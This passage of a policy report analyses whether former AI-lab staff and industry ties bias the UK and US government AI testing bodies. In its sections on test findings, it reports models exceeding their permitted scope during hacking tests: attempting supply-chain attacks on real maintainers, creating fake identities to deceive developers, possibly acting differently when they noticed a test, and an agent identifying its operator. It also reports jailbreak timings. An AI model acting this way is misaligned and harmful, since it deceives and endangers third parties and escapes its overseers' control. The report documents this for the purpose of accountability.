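Sunak's case shows how hard it is to tell whether the prospect of a job influenced an official's decision. In 2023 he let AI companies decide whether to give British testers access to their models, which suited the companies, and one of them, Anthropic, later hired him as an adviser. But a prime minister with no interest in such a job might well have made the same choice, and access is still voluntary under Andy Burnham, despite his warnings.

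Ball's case is hard to interpret because he may have agreed with OpenAI on many things before it offered him a job. Kalmenovitz and colleagues point out that companies may pick officials who already favoured business, in which case the officials' views led to the job, rather than the hope of a job shaping their views. Knowing the year in which Ball started discussing the job would help to separate the two explanations, as would comparing his advice on matters that affected OpenAI differently from its rivals.

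The patent study was persuasive because Tabakovic and Wollmann had a million decisions and could check how the same examiner treated other firms. An AI testing body may complete only a handful of major evaluations a year, so it could be impossible to tell a favour from an honest disagreement about one model.

Counting the officials who move to labs can also miss favours. The patent examiners were lenient towards firms that never hired them, apparently because those firms might have. A government tester could likewise spend years keeping on good terms with a lab in the hope of a job, never receive an offer, and so not appear in the count.

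The value of a former official's connections also depends on who is in power. Varnham O'Regan reports in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that Anthropic's recruitment of former Biden staff annoyed Trump officials who worked on AI. Incerti cites research in which former congressional staff's lobbying revenue fell sharply once the politicians they had worked for left office. The value of technical skill doesn't depend on elections in this way, which gives testers more reason than political advisers to invest in it.

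### Shares and stock-market listings

Labs often pay partly in shares, so the value of an offer depends on the company's future. According to City AM, Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, accumulated shares reportedly worth more than $19 million while working for Meta. OpenAI was preparing for a stock-market listing when it hired Ball, and *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) presents his recruitment as part of those preparations.

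Suppose the hypothetical £1 million offer consists of £400,000 in salary and £600,000 in shares each year. If the tester expects a listing to raise the share price by half, the offer is worth £1.3 million. The pay gap grows to £1,155,000, and raising the chance of getting the job by one percentage point is worth £11,550 instead of £8,550. If the tester expects the share price to halve, the same increase is worth £5,550.

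A planned stock market listing also creates a deadline, because a recruit has to join before the listing to benefit from a rise in the share price on the day. A bad test result would probably hurt the company most in the months before the listing. An official who is quietly discussing a job then has a much stronger reason to avoid trouble than one who imagines working at a lab in five years.

However, an official who hopes to join a company has no direct interest in a high share price before joining. A recruit who receives £600,000 worth of shares gets fewer of them if the price is high, and gains only if it rises later. Treating the company leniently therefore benefits the official financially only if it improves the chance of an offer or the company's prospects after the move.

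Lab alumni who keep their old shares can lose money from a critical report even if they never work for the lab again. If a former employee holds £2 million in shares and a report lowers the price by 1 per cent, that person loses £20,000, more than twice the value of a percentage point in the first example. Ian Hogarth removed this incentive when he sold his stake in Anthropic, but selling shares doesn't remove the incentive created by hoping for a future job.

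## Britain's AI Security Institute: the record

UK AISI is the clearest case of an oversight body with lab alumni in senior posts. By February 2024 it had begun testing models before their release. Nearly three years of results are now available to check the fear that lab alumni go easy on the labs, out of habit or in the hope of a job.

### Who runs the institute

The AI Security Institute listed six leaders in November 2026.

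| Leader | Post | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Henry de Zoete | Director | Technology investor and founder; former AI adviser to the prime minister |
| Nate Burnikell | Chief strategy officer | At the institute since it began; former deputy director |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director | Head of a research laboratory at Oxford |
| Pawan Mudigonda | Research director | Former research scientist at Google DeepMind |
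| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Technology investor and entrepreneur |
| Jade Leung | Vice-chair | Former head of OpenAI's governance team; AI adviser to the prime minister until September 2026 |

Only Mudigonda's and Leung's biographies mention a job at a frontier lab, but lab alumni have had more influence over the testing than this suggests. Leung was chief technology officer from May 2024 to September 2026. Geoffrey Irving, who also came from a lab, became chief scientist in 2024, though he is not on the November 2026 list. People from outside the labs have recently held the top management job. Adam Beaumont, formerly of GCHQ, was director at the end of 2025, and de Zoete has since taken over.

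The wider staff has had mixed backgrounds from the start. The team recruited professors from Oxford and Cambridge in its first 11 weeks, according to UK AISI's archive of organisational news. Over the next five months it added leaders from OpenAI, DeepMind and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. By May 2026 its employees came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The institute's public descriptions don't include the share of lab alumni or the teams they work in, so outsiders cannot compare teams full of lab alumni with teams that have none.

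Two senior people who recently left full-time posts did not go to labs. The Cabinet Office announced that Leung had stepped back because of personal circumstances and taken a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution alongside her remaining government roles. Antony Declercq, a policy specialist and former head of institutional strategy, joined the research organisation RAND Europe, according to his RAND staff profile. Neither case is much evidence of where the institute's engineers go.

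### What the testers found

The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the institute's testers had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had examined, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Xander Davies's red team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, longer than it used to take. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* covers the institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report, from December 2025. Over several generations of models, the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, which defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, had risen from minutes to several hours.

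The institute can also work quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Mythos, but kept it from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. Six days after the announcement, it published its findings, reporting a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. The speed is good evidence of state capacity, but the episode is weaker evidence of independence because the findings supported what Anthropic had already said about its model. A high score on hacking tests can even help a company persuade customers that its model is powerful.

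The institute soon ran the same tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the model passed an average of 71.4 per cent of expert-level hacking tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in two of ten attempts. Publishing rivals' scores side by side makes favouritism riskier, since a company that scored badly would have a reason to challenge the figures.

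**The August 2026 report** described unsanctioned actions that AI agents took on the live internet during a hacking test between 25 and 28 July, some of them directed at real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions in 122 attempts at two challenges and said it knew of no real-world harm, according to its technical paper, quoted by the developer Simon Willison (2026). The actions occurred in 10 of the 122 attempts, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. OpenAI attributed two of the 19 to its GPT-5.6 Sol and the others to another lab's models. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. It opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and approached the maintainer of an open-source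 project.

According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute disclosed all this on 4 August, a week after the last of the actions. An office that wanted above all to protect the labs, or itself, would have had good reasons to keep quiet. But the incident was also a failure of the institute's own controls. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. The institute had already had some warning in April, when an agent inside one of its isolated test environments worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator, despite its staff's countermeasures.

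OpenAI and Anthropic both lost control of hacking tests in the same period. This could be a sign that government testers had brought the labs' habits with them, including too much confidence in how well tests were contained. The same failures could also have happened if testers of all backgrounds had underestimated a new generation of models.

The institute's September 2026 findings on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are the strongest published evidence that it will contradict a company. Its staff tested Astra before the public release, in a simulation with the filters against hacking turned off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack outside the permitted scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The model created fake identities to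 deceive developers and used them to argue against accurate security reviews.

OpenAI had given customers nearly the opposite impression. At the launch, it said that Sol had gone beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent, as the security company Socket noted in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The figures come from different tests, so all may be accurate. The institute also cautioned that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, and that it often asked permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Even so, Astra occasionally carried out complete attacks after the testers had rewritten the instructions to rule them out.

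In November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they added that no reliable evidence showed these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Neither man's official biography mentions a job at a frontier lab.

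The following day the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated, well-defended company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) points out that the simulated company had no human defenders and that a configuration mistake had given the models a better starting position than the testers intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the network's design, still advised organisations to revisit their risk assessments. State capacity should work this way, with test findings informing public advice almost at once.

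### Whether former employers get gentler treatment

If lab alumni protected their old companies, the institute would probably be kindest to the labs with the closest ties to its leaders. For OpenAI, the published record is evidence against this. Leung, who had worked at OpenAI, was still the institute's chief technology officer when it published its findings on Astra. Anthropic's models accounted for most of the actions in the August report, and the institute's chair had been an early investor in Anthropic, though he had sold his stake.

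The AI Security Institute's treatment of Google is harder to judge. By the end of October 2026, the institute's blog had posts about named models from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese developers, but no title or summary in its index named a Gemini model. The institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and one of its two research directors used to work there. Judging whether this is favouritism would require knowing how early Google gives the institute its models, whether it agrees to publication, and how often Gemini appears in the longer reports. The New York Times named Gemini among the models with major gaps, so the institute has not kept Google's weaknesses entirely secret.

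### Access on the companies' terms

"Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Rishi Sunak told The New York Times. But the system he set up is voluntary, so a company that dislikes a finding can legally withhold its next model from testing. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) calls the company's arrangements with both governments "voluntary agreements".

The institute's officials also cannot hold back a model they consider dangerous. Ministers and Parliament decide whether to change this. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back a proposal by the MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government replied that this was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). A ban would go well beyond a power to delay releases, so the government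 could still grant that power after rejecting a ban. Declercq had led the government's work on what institutions AI security regulation would need while at the institute.

Accounts differ on how much the institute's testers know about how models are made. The institute claims "privileged access" to companies' approaches to development, but The New York Times reports that the companies do not tell its researchers how they train their top models. These accounts could both be true if a company describes its safety plans in general terms but withholds the details of its training data and methods. In that case, hiring a former DeepMind researcher would help the institute understand what the company says, but would not give it those details to check.

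The institute also keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. In November 2024 it announced that it had evaluated 16 models in its first year. Six days later it published its first blog post with a company's model in the title, about an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full account of how to get an anthrax recipe out of a chatbot would help people trying to get one.

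Withholding findings makes the institute hard to judge. Suppose its testers find ten serious flaws in a year and publish six. Secrecy about the other four might protect the public from terrorists who could use them, or it might keep them from embarrassing a company whose goodwill the institute needs. Outsiders cannot tell which from the six published findings, and the companies often know more about the other four than Parliament does.

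Partnerships bring the institute and industry even closer. The institute signed its research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025. In 2026 it added partnerships with ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, and Microsoft. The Microsoft partnership covers dangerous capabilities, safeguard testing and society's resilience to AI. The institute has also published research with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on how attackers can corrupt a model's training data. In October 2026 it set out plans to work with industry to develop technical best practice for frontier developers.

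Joint research can give testers knowledge they could not get otherwise, and the work with Anthropic produced an unflattering result, suggesting that such attacks may be easier than people had believed. But a partner has more to lose from a quarrel than an inspector does. The institute would have to judge Microsoft's safeguards while relying on Microsoft's cooperation in research on safeguards. That would be awkward whether the director came from GCHQ or from a lab.

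### From "safety" to "security"

Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, days after an international AI summit in Paris (ADS, *UK AI Security Institute established*, 2025). Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Other parts of his department would deal with bias. He also set up a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

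Some of the change was in name only. Kyle repeated the warning that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and the institute still studies loss of control. It has since published work on chatbots and voters, on persuasion, and on models that flatter their users. Dropping bias as a subject was a real loss, because the 2023 founding paper had included it among the likely subjects of the institute's early tests.

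The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation often critical of the technology industry, responded to the change through its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, who had worked at OpenAI before she helped the British taskforce. Her main concern was the use of frontier models in defence. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf (2025) welcomed signs that the British institute might investigate those risks, but warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would approve systems before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation, "insulated from industry partnerships".

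The later record contradicts only part of her warning. The Astra findings were not superficial, and the institute has kept its policy of not declaring models safe. But the government did not insulate its evaluations from partnerships, and the institute has since formed several more. Its public reports on hacking and safeguards also cannot show how well it examines the military uses that worried her most.

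Ministers made the formal decision. Kyle (2025) told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute", and he wrote in his letter that he had "instructed" it to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere. He cited national security, public expectations and the government's plans for growth. An elected government is entitled to choose such priorities, so the change is not in itself evidence of capture.

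Industry-trained staff may still have prepared the way for the change. Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Hogarth, the institute's chair, agreed, saying in remarks quoted by Raywood that its focus had been on security from the start. The founding paper contradicts them on the official remit, but they were more accurate about the work itself. The institute's first technical results, in May 2024, covered hacking, chemistry, biology, AI agents and safeguards, and the summary did not mention bias. If testers had already put bias aside, Kyle was partly approving their choice.

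Critics of lab alumni would predict this pattern, since people trained in a lab's safety team may see discrimination as somebody else's subject. An intelligence officer or a biologist might make the same choice for different reasons. Internal advice from before the Munich speech would help settle who wanted the change, especially if it showed lab alumni and academics disagreeing. Companies could also have influenced Kyle directly. His statement praised American companies for leading the way on security risks, but that is far from proof that they asked for the change.

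### Whether any company changed its plans

Companies have changed their safeguards because of outside tests. Davies told The New York Times that developers "actually strengthen their system with us". OpenAI says its work with the British and American testers strengthened its protections against biological misuse and helped it fix security flaws faster. Both the testers and the company benefit if the partnership looks useful, but their agreement is reasonable evidence that the tests lead to changes.

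A delayed release would be a harder test, because delay costs a company money and publicity. None of the prominent cases clearly passes it:

- Anthropic had already decided to keep Mythos from the public when UK AISI published its findings, and the company gave its own fears as the reason.
- OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, although the British testers had examined it beforehand. The institute published its full findings 25 days later. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company put the model in its "critical" category for cyber risk on the basis of its own investigation.
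- OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later that month. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* connects the decision to the same kind of danger that UK AISI had described, but does not say that the institute's findings caused it. Reuters reported that OpenAI had acted after internal safety tests.

The British findings reached the public on the day Astra came out, because OpenAI described independent evaluations in its technical documentation, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). According to Socket, OpenAI left them out of the launch announcement, which far more people would read. On 9 September OpenAI revised the system card to explain that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The company presented the revision as a fuller account of its own tests' limits, not as a response to the institute.

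The institute may have had more influence in private. A company could delay a launch by a week to repair a safeguard and never mention it, and the testers would have little reason to announce it either. After the July incident, in which agents in a government test went after real people, OpenAI promised to review its procedures for outside testing, CyberScoop reported. The review was a sensible step, but it also shows that OpenAI sets the terms of testers' access.

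### No comparable institute without lab alumni

It is hard to isolate what lab alumni contributed to UK AISI because Britain has no second institute with the same money, access and powers that never hired from a lab. CAISI has a much smaller budget and answers to a different government, so a difference between the two institutes' results would have several possible explanations. Comparing UK AISI with the science ministry of early 2023 has a similar problem, because lab alumni arrived at about the same time as academics, intelligence officers, computing power, outside partners and access to unreleased models.

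The institute published the Astra findings while a former OpenAI manager was its chief technology officer, so critics cannot claim that an oversight body with lab alumni in senior posts will always hide what embarrasses the labs. Nor can supporters credit lab alumni with everything the testers achieved, since Davies, who leads the red team, came from Harvard.

The institute's most serious weaknesses probably have little to do with anyone's previous job. Ministers, rather than testers, chose a voluntary system with no power over releases. Evidence that industry influence explains this choice would have to come from companies' dealings with ministers.

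Lab alumni could have the most influence, good or bad, on the institute's private judgements. A former DeepMind researcher might spot a flaw that everyone else had missed, or persuade colleagues that a real flaw was too minor to report. Neither would appear in the institute's publications. The institute could learn something about this influence by asking staff with lab experience and staff without it to rate the seriousness of the same past findings from its files, with the company's name hidden.

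## The United States: the record

The American testing centre has kept the same parent agency and much the same work since 2024, but very different people have run it. A former OpenAI researcher was its first head of AI safety. In 2026 the White House reportedly forced out a new director within days because he had worked at Anthropic, and a government scientist replaced him. Researchers can therefore compare officials from different backgrounds inside one organisation, which Britain's record doesn't allow. The comparison is rough, because a new president took office in between and changed the centre's purpose.

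### Paul Christiano and the first institute

In April 2024 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, made Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, where he was to design and run tests of frontier models. Christiano was one of the leading experts on such tests and had unusually close ties to the companies that made the models. He had led a team at OpenAI that tried to make language models do what people intend, then founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where ARC Evals began. He was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, until he stepped down to join the government.

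The best-known objection to him concerned his links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and had little to do with either company. VentureBeat reported in March 2024 that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over his expected appointment because they thought these links could compromise the institute's objectivity. Many effective altruists prioritize preventing human extinction, so a tester who shares their views might neglect more ordinary harms. This resembles the worry about cultural capture, except that the assumptions would have come from a philanthropic movement. The movement and the labs shared donors and friends, but that doesn't mean either acted on the other's behalf.

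The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) makes a related accusation about the White House. Jason Matheny, a senior technology adviser to President Biden, hired staff who went on to push for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and those staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. He held his White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT appeared and well before the institute existed, so the case is not evidence about the institute's tests. It does show that checking officials' former employers would miss some connections to a lab.

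The institute's results are better evidence about Christiano's influence than his connections are. In November 2024 the American and British governments published findings from a joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers found that most of the publicly available jailbreaks they tried got past the model's built-in safeguards. Christiano, the institute's head of safety, had been an Anthropic trustee seven months earlier, yet the institute published an unflattering result about the company. He may have played no part in that test, and the report came out four weeks after the model's release, too late to delay it. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that his ties protected Anthropic.

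### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

Two years later, a tie to Anthropic had become a political problem. In February 2026 the Pentagon effectively blacklisted the company after it refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct CAISI.

Accounts differ on whether Burns had taken office when he lost the job. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) relays a Washington Post report, based on anonymous sources, that he started work on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Officials were reportedly concerned that he had worked at Anthropic. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) wrote that the department had picked someone else while Burns was still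 "in the onboarding process". The Daily Signal, which published her article, later removed a statement that he would leave CAISI. MeriTalk has a third version, also from the Post, in which officials asked him to resign as director.

These accounts may describe the same four days, with Burns starting work before his appointment was complete. Several later articles say he had taken office, but they seem to rely on the Post, so they add little independent support.

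The reason for Burns's removal matters more than his exact status. The Commerce Department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. If the Post's sources are right, Burns lost the job because of his background in the labs, and political control explains that much better than industry staffing does.

There was a reasonable argument against appointing him. He had just left Anthropic, and as director he would have had to judge its models and those of its competitors while the company was fighting the government. He could have recused himself from work on Anthropic's models, but they were among the most important that CAISI had to test. However, nobody reported a similar concern about his time at OpenAI, which suggests that the White House was more concerned about the quarrel with Anthropic than about hiring from labs in general.

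Chris Fall, who got the job instead, had no such history. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* describes a career in government science, in which he ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, served as acting head of the department's advanced research agency and worked at the Office of Naval Research. In announcing his appointment, the Commerce Department said he brought "the scientific leadership needed" for America to lead the world in evaluating frontier models.

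Fall resigned in July. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said his appointment was always meant to be temporary, which the department's April statement had not mentioned. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had become head of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but still had not done so in November.

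The administration never explained why Fall left, so any account of his resignation is tentative. He had played little part in events for much of his short tenure. That July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a scheme to coordinate reports of security weaknesses across federal agencies, and left CAISI out of it. The instability at the top of the centre seems to have arisen because the administration had not decided what it wanted the centre to do. It did not come from lab alumni returning to industry, because neither Burns nor Fall was there long enough for that to be the problem.

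### The June order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security that gave much of the job of measuring models' hacking abilities to other parts of the government. The Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency were to build a classified process for measuring these abilities, and to decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director would decide when developers and researchers could see the assessments.

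A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's reporting, names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. Some officials complained that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

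Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He asked them to let CAISI continue its work and publish its research "to the extent possible". He did not oppose the classified process, and he praised the NSA's expertise. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's published work on security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models helps American businesses avoid unsafe products.

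Budd also described CAISI's experts as a trusted resource for the leading American labs. A critic of industry influence might see this as a warning, since a tester is not supposed to be a favourite of the companies it tests. But Budd's description also makes it less likely that the labs wanted to silence the centre, and OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the centre more support at about this time.

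The officials known to have shaped these decisions had not worked at AI labs. Cairncross had spent much of his career at the Republican National Committee, and Burns had been gone for more than a month. Lab staff inside CAISI therefore cannot explain the order, though a company could still have lobbied the White House for it. An earlier draft of the executive order reportedly gave the government 90 days to review a model, longer than the final version did, and companies had an obvious interest in a shorter wait. Records of who asked for the shorter review would be more informative than CAISI's personnel files.

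### What the centre went on to publish

CAISI still published some work after the reported order. On 17 July, more than five weeks later, it released *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page evaluation of a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers.

The evaluation contains a good deal of information about American models too, because CAISI used them for comparison. These are some of the scores for hacking, in per cent:

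| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ExploitBench: progress in turning known flaws in Chrome's software into attacks | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF Archive: difficult hacking puzzles solved | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |

Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 are Anthropic models, and GPT-5.5 is an OpenAI model. CAISI turned off some of their outer safeguards for these tests to measure what the models could do.

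The testers seem to have treated the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, fairly. They used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for mathematics, because scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. They also reproduced two of the company's results to check that they had set the model up correctly. An evaluator who wanted the model to look bad could have skipped both steps with few readers noticing.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and that publicly known attacks never hijacked it when it was working as an agent. But it answered sensitive biological questions far more often than the American models did, and it never refused to help in ten tasks that involved building an attack on software. Z.ai had placed its coding ability between that of two recent Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on a private test that CAISI had written, it did significantly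 worse than the older Opus 4.6. The evaluation is a good example of verification, and the centre completed it after one director had been dismissed and before another left.

The report used American models as the baseline for comparison, and all its conclusions were about the Chinese model. Readers got no comparable check of what Anthropic or OpenAI claimed about their own models.

A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed the same pattern. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average in the 32-step simulated attack that Britain had also used on GPT-5.5, and finished it in one of ten attempts. The written findings give an average of 28.5 steps for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. CAISI had named such models in its GLM-5.2 report only days before, so this was a small step towards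 discretion.

That was the last model evaluation in NIST's list of news from the centre as of mid-November, by which time the centre had gone four months without publishing a new one. Other publications continued. CAISI issued advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on draft guidance about measuring how much help a model gives its users. Because the centre was still publishing methods, the Associated Press was too sweeping when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

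Some test results on American models now reach the public through a company. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the data company Scale AI developed with CAISI and released in October. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. Meta, which builds frontier models, has owned nearly half of Scale since 2025. When a company with such an owner publishes the scores from a test that a government body helped to write, the public has to rely on the company's choices about what to release.

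### Capture, secrecy or trade policy

Since mid-2025, CAISI has mostly published reports on Chinese models. This pattern would be consistent with officials suppressing results on American models to protect the labs, but it could also have other explanations.

Secrecy may be one reason, but it does not fit all the evidence. A government might reasonably hide what the most capable models can do to a computer network, and the executive order's classified process suggests that officials had this in mind. There is less to hide about a Chinese open-weight model, because anyone can download it. But CAISI published hacking scores for Mythos Preview in July, after the reported order, and Britain published detailed findings about GPT-6 Astra in September, from which a foreign attacker could learn a lot about American models. Secrecy is also a better reason for withholding the details of an attack than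 for withholding a verdict on a company's safeguards.

Trade policy explains the choice of subjects well. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed CAISI's areas of focus, including tracking competition with China and supporting the adoption of American AI at home and abroad. Under its current mission statement, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre should also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. A centre with these instructions has an obvious reason to study DeepSeek and little reason to announce that an American model's safeguards are weak. CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, long before anyone reported an order to stop publishing.

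Trade policy is a convincing explanation for what CAISI tested, but a much less convincing one for what it found. If trade policy had dictated the results, the reports on Chinese models would presumably all have been unfavorable, but the GLM-5.2 assessment was mixed. The government also did not put keeping Chinese competitors out above every other consideration. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* describes several proposals to restrict Chinese models that officials shelved for fear of stifling innovation.

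CAISI's terms of access may also be part of the explanation, because American companies that volunteer their models may expect a say in what it publishes. But UK AISI relies on voluntary access too and still publishes results about named American models, so this cannot be the whole explanation either.

The remaining possible explanation is capture. On Carpenter and Moss's test, a critic would have to show that the companies acted to keep the evaluations from being published. No known evidence shows that they did, and OpenAI publicly took the opposite position. A weaker charge is more plausible. An administration that treats the labs' commercial success as a national interest may protect them without being asked, and the companies may have spent years encouraging that view. Even then, they would have influenced elected politicians and their aides rather than CAISI's staff, who had produced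 evaluations of American models and apparently continued to do so internally. Political control better explains why the evaluations disappeared from public view.

### The export order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the Trump administration also took the harshest known action by any government against a frontier lab's products. Citing national security, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls to bar foreign users from Anthropic's leading models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company took the models offline. Sy and Hudgins called the move unprecedented in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. The restrictions lasted nearly three weeks, until Lutnick said the company had dealt with the government's safety concerns.

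The order is evidence that Washington is not uniformly lenient towards the labs, since a government that wholly served the industry would not have taken one of a leading company's best products off the market. It also shows that the United States can act on a danger without a regulator like the EU AI Office. CAISI had no power to compel Anthropic, but the Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, used export law to halt the product within days.

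The order is weaker evidence that the government judged the danger well. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributes the outcome largely to personality clashes. A White House official told Axios that "our hands were tied", while a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. The official also said the dispute was unrelated to the earlier fight over the Pentagon, except that Anthropic had communicated badly in both. Technical findings may have been decisive, but the public cannot check this because no evaluation was published with the order.

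Industry was also involved. According to Axios, Amazon raised safety concerns about Anthropic with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Anthropic published a blog post dismissing Amazon's report. Amazon sells its own AI models but is also a large investor in Anthropic, so this wasn't simply a company using the state against a rival. The episode shows that officials can depend on industry for information when they are being strict as well as when they are being lenient. A testing centre with enough staff and standing could have told Bessent whether Amazon was right. Fall was holding technical meetings in Washington that month, but in none of these accounts did CAISI's tests play a part in the decision.

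### Investors in the White House

David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan had far more influence over American AI policy than anyone at CAISI. Axios called them key architects of the administration's agenda. Both came from venture capital, and their role was to shape policy, not to run tests.

Sacks also had money at stake. Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they receive a waiver. The White House gave Sacks two in 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. He had sold many holdings or was selling them, and the White House concluded that the rest were not large enough to affect his work. That November, The New York Times counted 449 investments that he or his firm held in companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied having a conflict of interest.

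The White House let Sacks, an investor with remaining stakes in AI companies, shape policy for the whole sector, but reportedly would not let Burns, a researcher, run a small testing centre because of his last employer. The two jobs are different, and it would matter whether Burns still had Anthropic shares. Even so, a government worried mainly about conflicts of interest would probably have been stricter with Sacks, who had more power and known financial interests. The White House's decisions are more consistent with concern about loyalty in a political dispute.

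Sacks's views are hard to explain as simple capture by frontier labs. In July 2026, after he had stepped down as AI czar, he criticised proposals to restrict Chinese models as serving OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called a "duopoly" trying to eliminate open-source competition. An investor in smaller companies might well hold this view, since many of them would like to build products on cheap open models. It could also be a sound argument about competition. Because AI companies' interests differ, anyone who accuses him of having served "the industry" would need to specify which part of it.

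After Sacks and Krishnan left their jobs, Ryan Baasch, a National Economic Council official who had worked with them, continued their efforts to stop states from passing their own AI laws. Companies that preferred one set of rules to fifty stood to gain. Industry backgrounds are a more plausible influence on this White House policy than on any decision at CAISI. But Trump knew the advisers' backgrounds when he chose them, and light regulation was his stated policy. Political control and industry staffing worked together in this case, and it would take internal records to separate their effects.

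### Sean Cairncross and inexperience

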